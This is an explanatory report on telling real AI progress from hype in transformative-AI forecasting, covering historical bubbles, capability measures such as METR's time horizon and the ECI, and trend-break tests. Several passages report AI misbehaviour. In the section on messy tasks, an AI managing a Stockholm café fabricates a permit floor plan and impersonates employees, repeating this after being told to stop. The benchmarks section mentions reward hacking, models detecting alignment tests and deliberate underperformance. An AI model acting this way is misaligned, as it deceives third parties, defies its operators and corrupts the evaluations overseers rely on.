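# Separating real AI progress from hype when forecasting transformative AI

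## Why capability, expectations and prices must be measured separately

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence with a large and lasting effect on living standards, economic growth or human survival. Economists, AI companies, governments and hobbyists usually forecast its arrival as a timeline, meaning a probability distribution over dates. For example, a forecaster might put 20% on arrival before 2030, 50% on arrival before 2040 and 10% on it never arriving. Any timeline depends on how the forecaster defines the event. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, look for effects on living standards, chiefly through consumption or existential risk. Many other forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work. AGI could exist for years before living standards changed much.

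### Three kinds of evidence

Nobody can observe in advance when transformative AI will arrive, so forecasters work from what they can observe now. Capability measures, such as scores on a fixed test, record what AI systems can do. A capability trend is the change in such a measure over time. Stated forecasts record what people believe, including survey respondents, users of forecasting websites and heads of AI companies. Market prices record what investors will pay for shares and bonds.

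Capability, expectations and prices affect one another. When a company releases a better model, forecasters bring their dates forward and investors revise what they will pay for shares, as they should when they get new evidence. But prices and expectations also affect capability. A high share price lets a company raise money cheaply and spend it on chips and data centres, which raises capability later. Executives' optimistic forecasts also help to raise that money. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of about $765 billion in AI-related capital spending for 2026. Forecasters also watch share prices and read each other's forecasts. If test scores improve, timelines shorten and share prices rise in the same month, these may be three separate pieces of evidence, or one piece reflected in all three measures.

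Andrews and Farboodi found that AI capability, expectations and prices moved together. They sorted 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which leading laboratories released major models by whether the median AGI date on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, moved earlier or later. Long-term US government bond yields fell around the releases, mostly around those where the Metaculus date moved earlier. The pattern suggests that investors respond to AI news, but we cannot tell from it what AGI date they expect or whether they are right.

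In this report, hype means expectations that rise faster than the evidence for them warrants. Detecting it requires comparing a forecast with a measure of capability. Prices need a different benchmark, fundamental value, which is what an asset is worth given the best forecast of its future payments, discounted to today. If an asset pays C₁ next year, C₂ the year after and so on, and the discount rate is r, its fundamental value is C₁/(1+r) + C₂/(1+r)² + …, or C/r if it pays the same amount C every year forever. *Cross-Section of a ‘Bubble’* (Campbell, 2010) quotes an 1845 pamphlet advising investors that, at an interest rate of 4%, a £100 railway share paying 6% was worth £150 and one paying 10% was worth £250.

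A bubble is a period in which prices exceed fundamental value because buyers expect further price rises. Wang and Chen write the price as P = F + B, fundamental value plus a bubble component. B pays no income, so a buyer will hold it only if they expect it to be worth more later. If the discount rate is constant and investors are indifferent to risk, B must grow at that rate on average for as long as it survives. Nobody can observe F directly, and an analyst who leaves some future income out of their estimate will find a bubble where none exists. In everyday speech, a bubble is a steep price rise followed by a crash. Anyone can see that pattern on a chart afterwards, but it doesn't show whether the high price was a mistake.

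### Real or illusory trend, fair or inflated price

A technological trend can be real or illusory, and the price of the assets built on it can be fair or inflated. There are historical examples of three of the four combinations, though one is disputed.

| | Price near fundamental value | Price above fundamental value |
|---|---|---|
| Real trend | British railways, 1830s | Dot-com shares, late 1990s; British railways, 1840s (disputed) |
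| Illusory trend | No well-documented case | AI in the 1980s, roughly |

A crash is poor evidence that the earlier price was too high. At the height of Britain's railway mania in the 1830s, investors committed over 8% of the country's GDP because a couple of early lines had succeeded. Share prices then collapsed, and the railways cost twice as much as planned. Yet *This time is different* (Odlyzko 2010) shows that the investors did well in the end. By June 1835, someone who bought one original share in the London and South Western Railway and took up every later offering had paid in £10 and held something worth £5.50. By the end of 1843, the same investor had paid in £95.50 and held shares worth £172.

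That success encouraged the far larger Railway Mania of the 1840s. Parliament authorised 805 miles of new railway in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Demand was growing, and passenger receipts on the ten largest railways rose 41% between 1843 and 1846, but shareholders still lost heavily. Charlotte Brontë owned shares that were originally priced at £50, had once reached £120 and were down to £20 at the end of 1849. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, argues that trustworthy figures available at the time showed there would never be enough traffic to produce the expected profits.

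Campbell disagrees. He ran a separate regression for each of 417 weeks from 1843 to 1850, comparing established railways with twenty large companies in other industries. After he controlled for dividends, risk and later dividend growth, railway shares were not significantly more expensive than the others in any week. A rough calculation supports his argument. Average dividends on the established lines rose from 4.3% in 1843 to 7.2% in July 1847, then fell to 2.9% at the end of 1850. By the pamphlet's rule, a £100 share was worth about £108, then £180, then £73. Campbell's index of railway share prices followed a similar pattern, rising from 1,000 to 1,718 and then falling to 727, although prices peaked almost two years before dividends.

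This defence of the market has two weaknesses. Campbell's test uses dividends that the companies later paid, which no buyer in 1845 could have known, and his sample leaves out the new lines whose promotion drove the mania. Campbell's own *Myopic Rationality in a Mania* (2012) concludes that investors predicted short-term dividend changes well and longer-term ones badly. So the price of an established railway in 1845 was defensible if a buyer looked a couple of years ahead, but much too high if the buyer looked five years ahead. A buyer of AI shares also has to judge whether a price that is defensible over the next couple of years is too high over a longer period.

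The dot-com boom is less contested. According to *Bubbles and Crashes*, an index of 400 internet shares rose tenfold from the end of 1997 to March 2000 and lost 80% of its value in the next nine months. Search engines, online shops and cloud computing became central to the economy, as Wang and Chen point out, but many of the firms investors had bought shares in never earned enough to justify their share prices.

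AI has had booms of its own. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that the field had fallen far short of its promises, and most British universities lost their public funding for AI. Enthusiasm returned in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. Companies bought these programs and special computers to run them. The programs worked in narrow domains, but they were expensive to maintain and did not lead to broader competence. The trend that investors and governments thought they were funding was largely illusory. The market for the special computers collapsed in 1987, and research funding shrank again. The term "inflated price" fits this episode only loosely, because much of the money came from government budgets and there is no good share index to examine.

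An illusory trend leaves little trace if investors refuse to pay for it, which may be why no clear example exists. The closest case in telecommunications involves planners, not investors. The number of modems in the United States grew about 60% a year from 1965 to 1970, a pace that would have produced some 200 billion by 2000. Projections made around 1970 instead assumed growth of 25 to 30% a year, which turned out to be about right (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001, *Growth of the Internet*).

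Different parts of the AI industry may belong in different cells of the table. In May 2026, Wang and Chen found that the largest public suppliers of AI infrastructure had solid revenue, while some model developers, application firms and data-centre projects had bubble-like pricing.

### The internet that doubled every 100 days

A well-documented case of a real trend with a false growth rate attached to it comes from the late 1990s. In April 1998 a US Department of Commerce white paper said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Odlyzko (2010) traced the claim's source in *off-topic: historical query concerning the Internet bubble*, a message to a network engineers' mailing list. The department credited UUNET, a large carrier owned by the telephone company WorldCom, by way of a paper from the firm Inktomi, which named UUNET's Mike O'Dell. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery*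 adds that an industry association traced the claim to a WorldCom press release of February 1997, and that Inktomi's data stopped in 1996. Odlyzko found that when O'Dell and his colleague John Sidgmore gave the 100-day figure between 1997 and 2001, they were usually referring to capacity, and only to UUNET's, but others repeated it as the growth rate of all internet traffic.

Doubling every 100 days means growth by a factor of 2^(365/100), or about 12.6, each year. Coffman and Odlyzko, then both at AT&T's research laboratory, estimated that actual traffic on US backbones, the long-distance links that join networks together, roughly doubled each year. The table compares their estimates with two projections from the 1996 level, one at each rate.

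| December | Estimated traffic (terabytes a month) | If it doubled yearly | If it doubled every 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 3,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 6,000 | 236,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 12,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 24,000 | 37 million |

The estimates are loose because most carriers kept their figures private, and by "doubling" Coffman and Odlyzko mean growth of anywhere from 70% to 150% a year. That imprecision hardly matters when the rival claim is wrong by a factor of a thousand after four years. The rival claim originated in a real period of rapid growth, when traffic rose from 16.3 terabytes a month at the end of 1994 to about 1,500 two years later, or nearly tenfold a year. People kept quoting that rate long after growth had slowed.

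Simple arithmetic would have exposed the error. In *Internet growth*, Odlyzko extended a three-month doubling of traffic from 1994 to the end of 2000 and divided the result among 500 million users. Each user would have been moving 1.5 million bits a second around the clock. Most people at the time connected through modems that carried at most 28,000 bits a second, typically for less than an hour a day.

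Prominent people repeated the claim anyway. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote that data traffic in 1999 was doubling every 90 days. James Crowe, head of the network builder Level 3, told financial analysts in 2000 that a doubling every three or four months proved fibre supply could not keep up with demand. Coffman and Odlyzko had already published a better estimate, about 100% a year, in *The size and growth rate of the Internet* in October 1998, some 17 months before dot-com shares peaked. Experienced engineers at the large networks also knew the popular figure was false. When Odlyzko later asked them why they had kept quiet, some mentioned loyalty to colleagues, and one said openly that the figure was useful in budget fights. At the end of 2000, AT&T's internet division was still telling customers that traffic grew tenfold a year.

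The carriers built for the traffic they had heard about. In June 2001 the Deseret News reported, in *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*, that companies had spent $35 billion in two years laying 100 million miles of fibre around the world, and that 5% of the fibre in the ground was active. Odlyzko estimates that about $100 billion was wasted on American long-haul networks alone. The two figures count different things, and both are rough. Hogendorn (2004), in *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001*, disputes that there was much overbuilding. He separated the routes that carriers owned from those they swapped or leased, and found excess only in the swaps and leases. The traffic myth was also not the only cause of the boom, which Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, attribute to changes in technology and regulation.

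Investors could not have worked out the right price from the correct growth rate alone, because traffic does not determine income. Coffman and Odlyzko estimate that American mobile phones carried about 1,500 terabytes a month at the end of 2000, while the internet backbones carried at least 20,000. Yet the mobile companies took in more than twice as much money as the sellers of basic internet connections. AI benchmark scores may also be only loosely related to AI companies' profits.

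Internet traffic, meanwhile, roughly doubled during 2000, the year dot-com shares crashed, and in 2003 Odlyzko reported that it was still growing at close to that pace. *The Growth Rate and the Nature of Internet Traffic* (Odlyzko, 2017) describes a long, gradual decline in the growth rate. Anyone who used share prices to judge the internet's growth would have guessed far too high in 1999 and far too low in 2001.

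A forecaster of AI should therefore begin with capability, choosing the measures and testing whether the pace of progress on them has changed. The next step is to examine stated forecasts and check whether people have overreacted to recent news or copied one another. Prices come last because interpreting them requires an independent estimate of fundamental value. The forecaster can safely combine the three only after completing these steps.

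## Choosing measures of AI capability

Most public arguments about the pace of AI progress rely on the time horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) or pretraining loss. The time horizon measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. The ECI combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into one number. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text. At the end of 2025, a forecaster who relied on only one of these measures could have concluded that AI was improving explosively, steadily or hardly at all, depending on which one they chose.

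### The time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, starts by timing people. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and gives them self-contained problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. One problem, which the newsletter Understanding AI describes, takes programmers about eight hours and involves writing custom code for graphics chips to handle trade executions without losing any existing functions. AI agents then attempt the same problems, six times each. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers fit a logistic curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the human time:

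P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t))

Here t is the human time and α controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the time horizon. Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and an α of 0.6, with logarithms to base 2. Its predicted chance of success is 65% on a one-hour task, 35% on a four-hour task and 23% on an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon is about 24 minutes.

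METR prefers the 50% threshold because measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would distort the result. A 50% success rate is an average over tasks on which the model's reliability can vary widely. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Letting the model try again helps only on the tasks with mixed results.

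The human completion times are a weak point. The contractors start each task without background knowledge, so METR thinks its figures overstate how long an expert would need. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, suggests someone who already knew the software might need only a tenth of the time in some cases. But the average also leaves out people who failed, which biases the figures downward on hard tasks because they cover only those good enough to finish.

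METR often has no measured human times for long tasks. In January 2026 it expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that take people eight hours or more. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, only five of those 31 had measured human times, and the rest had estimates. The expansion also showed how much the results depend on the mix of tasks. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and that of an early version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, although neither model had changed.

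Leading models then became too capable for the tasks to measure reliably. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Companies have since released stronger models. As of late 2026, the time horizon can therefore show that a leading model has passed a certain level, but it can't rank leading models or show how quickly they are improving.

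### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ordinary benchmarks have a similar problem. Early models score near zero, later ones score near 100%, and the test is informative only in between. The research group Epoch AI built the ECI to join many benchmarks into one longer scale. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that examiners also use to compare people who took different tests. As the reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes, the method can estimate a model's score from any subset of the benchmarks, so nobody has to run every model on every test. The formula is:

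score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models of similar ability. Epoch AI estimates all these values together, using about 50 benchmarks and 200 models.

Suppose model A scores 88% on a benchmark, model B scores 27%, and α is 1. Rearranging the formula gives C − D = ln(score/(1 − score)). This is ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2 for A and ln(0.27/0.73) ≈ −1 for B, so the models are about three units apart, whatever the benchmark's difficulty. Rises from 27% to 50% and from 88% to 95% each count as about one unit. If α were 2, the same scores would put A and B only about 1.5 units apart.

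Epoch AI then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These reference points are a convention, so a score of 150 doesn't mean 15% more capability than 130. In Epoch AI's table from the end of 2025, the original GPT-4 scored 126, with an interval from 115 to 133, and Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score, 154. Because the method works with any subset of benchmarks, Epoch AI can add harder ones as models improve. The ECI can therefore still distinguish between models that are too capable for METR's tasks to measure well.

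### Pretraining loss

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains pretraining loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, a model assigns a probability p to "chocolate". Its loss on that word is −ln p, which is 0.92 if p is 40% and 0.22 if p is 80%. The pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average loss over every token in a test set, and lower is better.

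Companies rarely published these figures until 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist released a record of them in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki proposed that developers use the measure to compare models and set shared safety standards. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), the record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, which OpenAI scored on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. OpenAI reported a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and said that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, according to a summary by overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If those are ordinary averages per token, the typical probability that the models gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and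 then to 47%. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer published that company's own loss curve, which also falls over time, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

Measuring loss doesn't require human graders, who may disagree, or a list of tasks, which models may eventually all solve. But loss leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining, including through reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards successful attempts at tasks. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Over the same period, the ECI rose from 126 to 152, so anyone tracking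 only loss would have wrongly thought that OpenAI's progress had stalled.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov estimated how much progress pretraining loss does not capture. He compared the ECI scores of open-weight reasoning models with equal pretraining loss. Their scores still rose 52% as fast as the overall trend for the best open models, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. Ivanov cautions that the figure may not hold for the leading closed models.

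Comparing losses between companies is also difficult, because they divide text into tokens differently and train on different data. For this reason, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) uses benchmarks instead of loss to compare models trained on different datasets. The same concern applies within OpenAI's record, since adding more code to the training data will probably improve a model's predictions of code, whether or not the model improves at anything else. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be a measurement artefact. *Don't Worry About the Vase* describes that as unlikely but possible, since OpenAI acknowledges that its sample is small.

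### Exponential or linear?

There is a good argument that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size. Celsius does, since one degree is the same amount of warming at any point on the scale. A forecaster needs equal units to say that one release was a bigger advance than another, or that progress is gradually speeding up.

The formulas for the ECI and the time horizon are nearly identical, but the first has C and D where the second has log h and log t. If C rises by the same amount every year and log h rises with it, h is multiplied by the same factor every year. The ECI chart then shows a straight line and the time-horizon chart shows an exponential curve, but both describe the same progress, and we can't use the data to decide which shape is right. Recent data roughly fit this account. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and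 Wiblin puts the time horizon's doubling time since mid-2024 at four months. At those rates, each doubling corresponds to a little under five ECI points.

Treating hours as units of capability has strange consequences. After METR corrected an error in March 2026, its time horizon estimates were 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. Measured this way, the 426-minute gain from a single version update was larger than all earlier AI progress combined. Hours are a reasonable unit of economic value, since employers pay for work by the hour, but the time people need also rises very steeply with difficulty. A mathematics student might finish an exercise in an hour that would take a beginner weeks of study, yet few people would call the student a hundred times better at mathematics. Some of the exponential growth in time horizons may therefore come from how people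 slow down on hard problems.

The ECI avoids that oddity only by assuming a particular S-shaped curve. Other curves would fit the benchmark results about as well and would change the gaps between models, though probably not the general picture. Loss has an exact unit, but it measures only how well a model predicts. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) describes research on forecasting specific abilities from scale as less conclusive than work on scaling in general. OpenAI matched its mathematics results to a loss of 0.76 after the fact. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level.

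Some claims hold up however we stretch the scale:

- **Rankings.** If one model scores above another by more than the margin of error, it stays above.
- **Dated thresholds.** For example, GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of more than two hours on METR's original task set.
- **Sharp breaks in a trend.** A smooth change of scale can bend a line but can't remove a corner. The corner may still come from the test, for instance where an easy set of tasks gives way to a harder one.

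Calling one AI system "twice as capable" as another is unjustified, and so is calling progress "exponential" unless the speaker names the unit. Claims of gradual acceleration are also doubtful, because the same progress could be linear on another equally reasonable scale. Forecasters can't predict when AGI will arrive by extending a trend line unless they have separate evidence about which score corresponds to AGI.

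### Gaming, contamination and tests built around current models

Benchmark designers want to separate today's best models, so they avoid tests that all models pass or all models fail. As a result, the benchmarks change along with the models. If real progress slowed while new benchmarks became more sensitive to small differences, a combined index could keep rising at the old rate. The ECI's α values should correct for this, but only if every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, and in practice the curves vary.

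In 2024, designers released many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, just as companies released models trained to reason in steps. METR's tasks similarly shift from very short software actions to longer projects. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon may therefore agree partly because both moved to tests that suited the new models.

Companies also train for the abilities that tests measure. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and coding is the clearest case. Wiblin argues that METR's tasks therefore cover what AI may be best at. Consistent with this, Epoch AI found acceleration in three of the four metrics it checked, but not in WeirdML V2. That test gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, a setting that recent training has not emphasised.

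Contamination and reward hacking can both inflate scores. Contamination occurs when a test's questions or answers are in the training data, which lets a model score well from memory. Private tasks reduce this risk, and METR uses outside services for its tests only if they agree not to keep the data. An agent reward hacks when it gets the points without doing the work, for example by exploiting a fault in the scoring program. METR uses software to flag suspicious runs and has people review them.

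Scores can also be too low. METR's *Notes* (November 2026) reports that recent models are increasingly able to tell tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) from tests of capability, often because something in the environment looks fake. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) raises the possibility that capable models will deliberately underperform on some evaluations. A model may also fail at tasks it could otherwise do if the developer's chosen setup gives it poor tools or too little computing time.

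### Clean tasks and messy ones

METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a computer can check. Most jobs are messier. A shop manager, for example, has to decide what needs attention, deal with suppliers and staff, and make choices whose effects may not show for months. In July 2026, Wiblin gathered results from several tests of this kind of work.

| Test | What the AI does | Result for leading models | For comparison |
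|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Well-specified computer tasks from 44 professions | Graders preferred the human answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time | The best models beat humans about 40% of the time in September 2025 |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Runs a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 | About $10,000 | Over $60,000 for a good human player, by the designers' estimate |
| AA-Briefcase | Does a month's work in fields such as product management, using thousands of disorganised files | Claude Fable completed everything in about 3% of tasks | None given |
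| Andon Labs café, Stockholm | Manages a real café | Bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months | Many new cafés run by people also fail |
| Andon Labs shop, San Francisco | Manages a real shop | Bank balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months | None given |

The GDPval result is less impressive than it looks because the 2026 figures come from AI graders, which may favour answers written by AI, whereas OpenAI used human graders in 2025. But less than a year earlier, AI graders had preferred the human answers, so the models have clearly improved. The Vending-Bench result may understate what models can do. The most profitable strategy involves ruthless bargaining with suppliers, and some recent models earn less because their developers trained them to behave more ethically.

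The café and the shop are the most realistic tests, but they are only two businesses, and much of the shop's money went on San Francisco rent. The AI manager of the Stockholm café hired two baristas, arranged electricity and broadband, and sold $10,378 worth of coffee and pastries. It also invented a floor plan for a permit application, bought 120 eggs for a café that couldn't cook them, and impersonated an employee while applying for an alcohol licence. After its operators told it to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. Wiblin thinks models are improving at this kind of work, but points out that nobody can yet measure whether the gap between their performance on it and on clean tasks is narrowing or widening.

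Software allows a closer comparison because researchers can judge the same work by both clean and messy standards. In the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, agents fix real problems in public code and automated tests check the fixes. In March 2026, METR reported that the projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed. The blog Entropic Thoughts then reanalysed the acceptance rate over time and found that a flat line predicted the results better than METR's gently rising one, with a squared error of 0.0100 against 0.0129. The data may only have been too noisy to reveal a slow improvement, and the agents are now out of date. But the finding shows how a benchmark score can rise without a matching rise in work that people will accept.

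METR has also tried to measure productivity directly. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* reports that in a randomised trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers worked 19% more slowly when they could use AI. A follow-up with later models suggested that AI now makes developers substantially faster, but METR considers the follow-up's design unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, or held back tasks, because they expected AI to help and didn't want to work without it. The remaining tasks were probably ones where AI helped less, so the raw data probably understated the benefit. Many developers also ran several agents at once, which makes the time spent on any single task hard to interpret. The 2025 slowdown is therefore poor evidence about current tools, and the follow-up doesn't give a precise estimate of their effect.

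### Criteria for a good measure

A forecaster should fix the measure in advance, including the test version, threshold and date. When METR changed its tasks, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose from under two and a half hours to over three and a half. A forecast that GPT-5 would reach three hours would have been wrong on the old tasks but right on the new ones.

The measure should also be hard to train for. Keeping the tasks private helps, and so does using long projects with many ways to succeed, although long projects cost more to run and produce noisier results.

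Publicity should not affect the result of a measure of AI capability. Surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them don't meet this standard, because enthusiasm can change the answers. METR's follow-up trial shows that a randomised design can fail too, if participants' beliefs determine which tasks they submit. Company revenue reflects what customers will pay, but fashion can raise that too.

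Finally, the measure should be tied to an outcome that matters. For transformative AI, that means living standards, economic growth or human survival, and benchmark scores are only indirectly related to these. Whether an AI-run shop can cover its costs for a year without human rescue would be a more direct measure, especially if other shops could repeat the result.

No current measure meets all four criteria. The ECI is the most useful of the three for ranking current models, but forecasters should pair it with a few practical thresholds with dates attached. Pretraining loss can add early information about the next generation of models if the models compared come from one company and are evaluated on the same test set.

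## Testing whether the pace of progress has changed

After choosing a measure, a forecaster has to estimate how fast it is rising and whether that rate has changed. The answer can move a forecast by most of a year. Charts are a poor guide, because two or three strong releases in a row look like an acceleration, and so can a change in the tests.

Suppose a model reached a time horizon of 16 hours in May 2026, and a forecaster wants to know when models will reach a month of full-time work, or about 167 hours. That takes log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4 doublings. Wiblin puts the doubling time at seven months until mid-2024 and four months since. At seven months each, the doublings take about 24 months, which gives May 2028. At four months each, they take about 14 months, which gives July 2027. Both dates assume that the trend continues well beyond the range of METR's tasks, and neither is a forecast of when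 AI will be able to do a person's job for a month.

### How the start date decides the answer

The doubling time depends heavily on which models the analyst includes. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, it reported the trend from several start dates. The last column applies METR's new estimates to the example above.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | From 16 to 167 hours |
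|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days | 22 months |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days | 15 months |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days | 10 months |

METR calls 196 days "7 months", but it is closer to six and a half, so the first row gives 22 months rather than 24. The new-task figure in that row relies on old-task results for models from before 2023.

Errors in the human completion times can shift the time horizons substantially without much changing their doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data to allow for failed human attempts and for times that METR had only estimated. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because multiplying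 all the horizons by the same number shifts the trend line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would cause such an error.

Moving the start date from 2019 to 2024 cuts the doubling time by more than half, and neither date is obviously right. If the pace changed during a long trend, the trend averages two different rates and may not match the pace in any period. A short trend is based on few models. People also tend to choose a recent start date because they have already noticed that recent progress is fast, which guarantees a steep trend.

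### Epoch AI's test

In April 2026, Epoch AI ran a test that leaves the analyst less freedom. It fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index it built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another it built from the coding test WeirdML V2. In these curves, y is the score and t is the number of years since the first observation.

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
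|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant |
| Two separate lines | One for reasoning models, one for the rest | One jump and one change of pace |
| Broken line | A straight line with at most one break | Constant, or one change at a date that the data determine |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but more and more gradually |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
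| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises at a rate that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Multiplies by the same factor each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at date t₀ |

Because the time horizon enters as a logarithm, a straight line there already means exponential growth in hours.

Judging curves on the data used to fit them favours flexible curves. The quadratic becomes a straight line when c is zero, so its best fit can never be worse than the line's. Epoch AI therefore used expanding-window cross-validation, which scores each curve on models released after those used to fit it. For the ECI, it first fitted the curves to models released up to June 2024 and measured how far they missed the scores of later ones. It then added the next model, refitted the curves and measured again, repeating this until the data ran out. The overall score is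 the root mean square error, so misses of 2 and 6 points give √((4 + 36)/2), or about 4.5. Epoch AI chose in advance to judge the curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead, a compromise between testing forecasts over a meaningful distance and having only a short history of data.

One step can be done crudely by hand. In Epoch AI's table of scores, the best ECI result rose from 118.6 for GPT-3.5 in March 2022 to 132.3 for Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024, or about 6 points a year. A straight line through those two points reaches 136 in December 2024, but OpenAI's o1 scored 142 that month. A curve that bent upwards would have come closer, but it would have predicted badly if progress had levelled off.

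With so few models, a single release can change which curve ranks first. Epoch AI checked whether dropping any one observation would change the ranking, and counted a curve among the best if it overtook the top-ranked curve in at least 5% of these trials. This is a rough stability check, not a formal significance test. Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, including one that filled in the days between releases so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress. Its broad conclusions held in all four.

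Progress has sped up since 2023 on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, where two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, fit the results best. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, started higher than the others and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line fit best, but Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

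Several accelerating curves fit individual metrics nearly as well as the two lines did, but the forecasts differ greatly. Two lines imply a constant pace from now on, while a hyperbola implies infinite scores on a particular date. The test is therefore good evidence that progress sped up, but it can't reliably show whether progress is still speeding up.

Cross-validation also can't remove hindsight from the choice of curves. Epoch AI drew up its list in 2026, when everyone knew about reasoning models. Nobody forecasting in June 2024 would have drawn a separate line for a kind of model that no company had released. The cause of the acceleration is also unsettled, because companies expanded reinforcement learning and models began to use more computing power per answer at about the same time as reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the ECI's growth rose by 90% in April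 2024 and the time horizon's by 40% in October 2024. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after the estimated break in the ECI. Break dates estimated from so few models are imprecise, so the mismatch casts more doubt on reasoning models as the cause than on the acceleration itself.

### Three metrics that share a cause

If three tests were independent and each had a 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance of all three giving a false alarm would be one in a thousand. If the three always moved together, it would still be 10%. Epoch AI's three agreeing metrics are much closer to the second case, because they score many of the same models, mostly on programming and mathematics, where companies have concentrated their training. More training on such problems would raise all three metrics but might not bring a similar improvement in other tasks,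 such as managing a shop.

Some of the break in the time-horizon trend may come from the scale used to measure it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was almost flat between two and 30 minutes, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. On METR's new tasks, GPT-4o had a horizon of about five minutes in May 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about an hour in February 2025, so leading models were crossing this easier range when the trend appeared to steepen. This can't explain all of the steepening, because the horizon then rose from one hour to about five between February and November 2025, doubling every four months.

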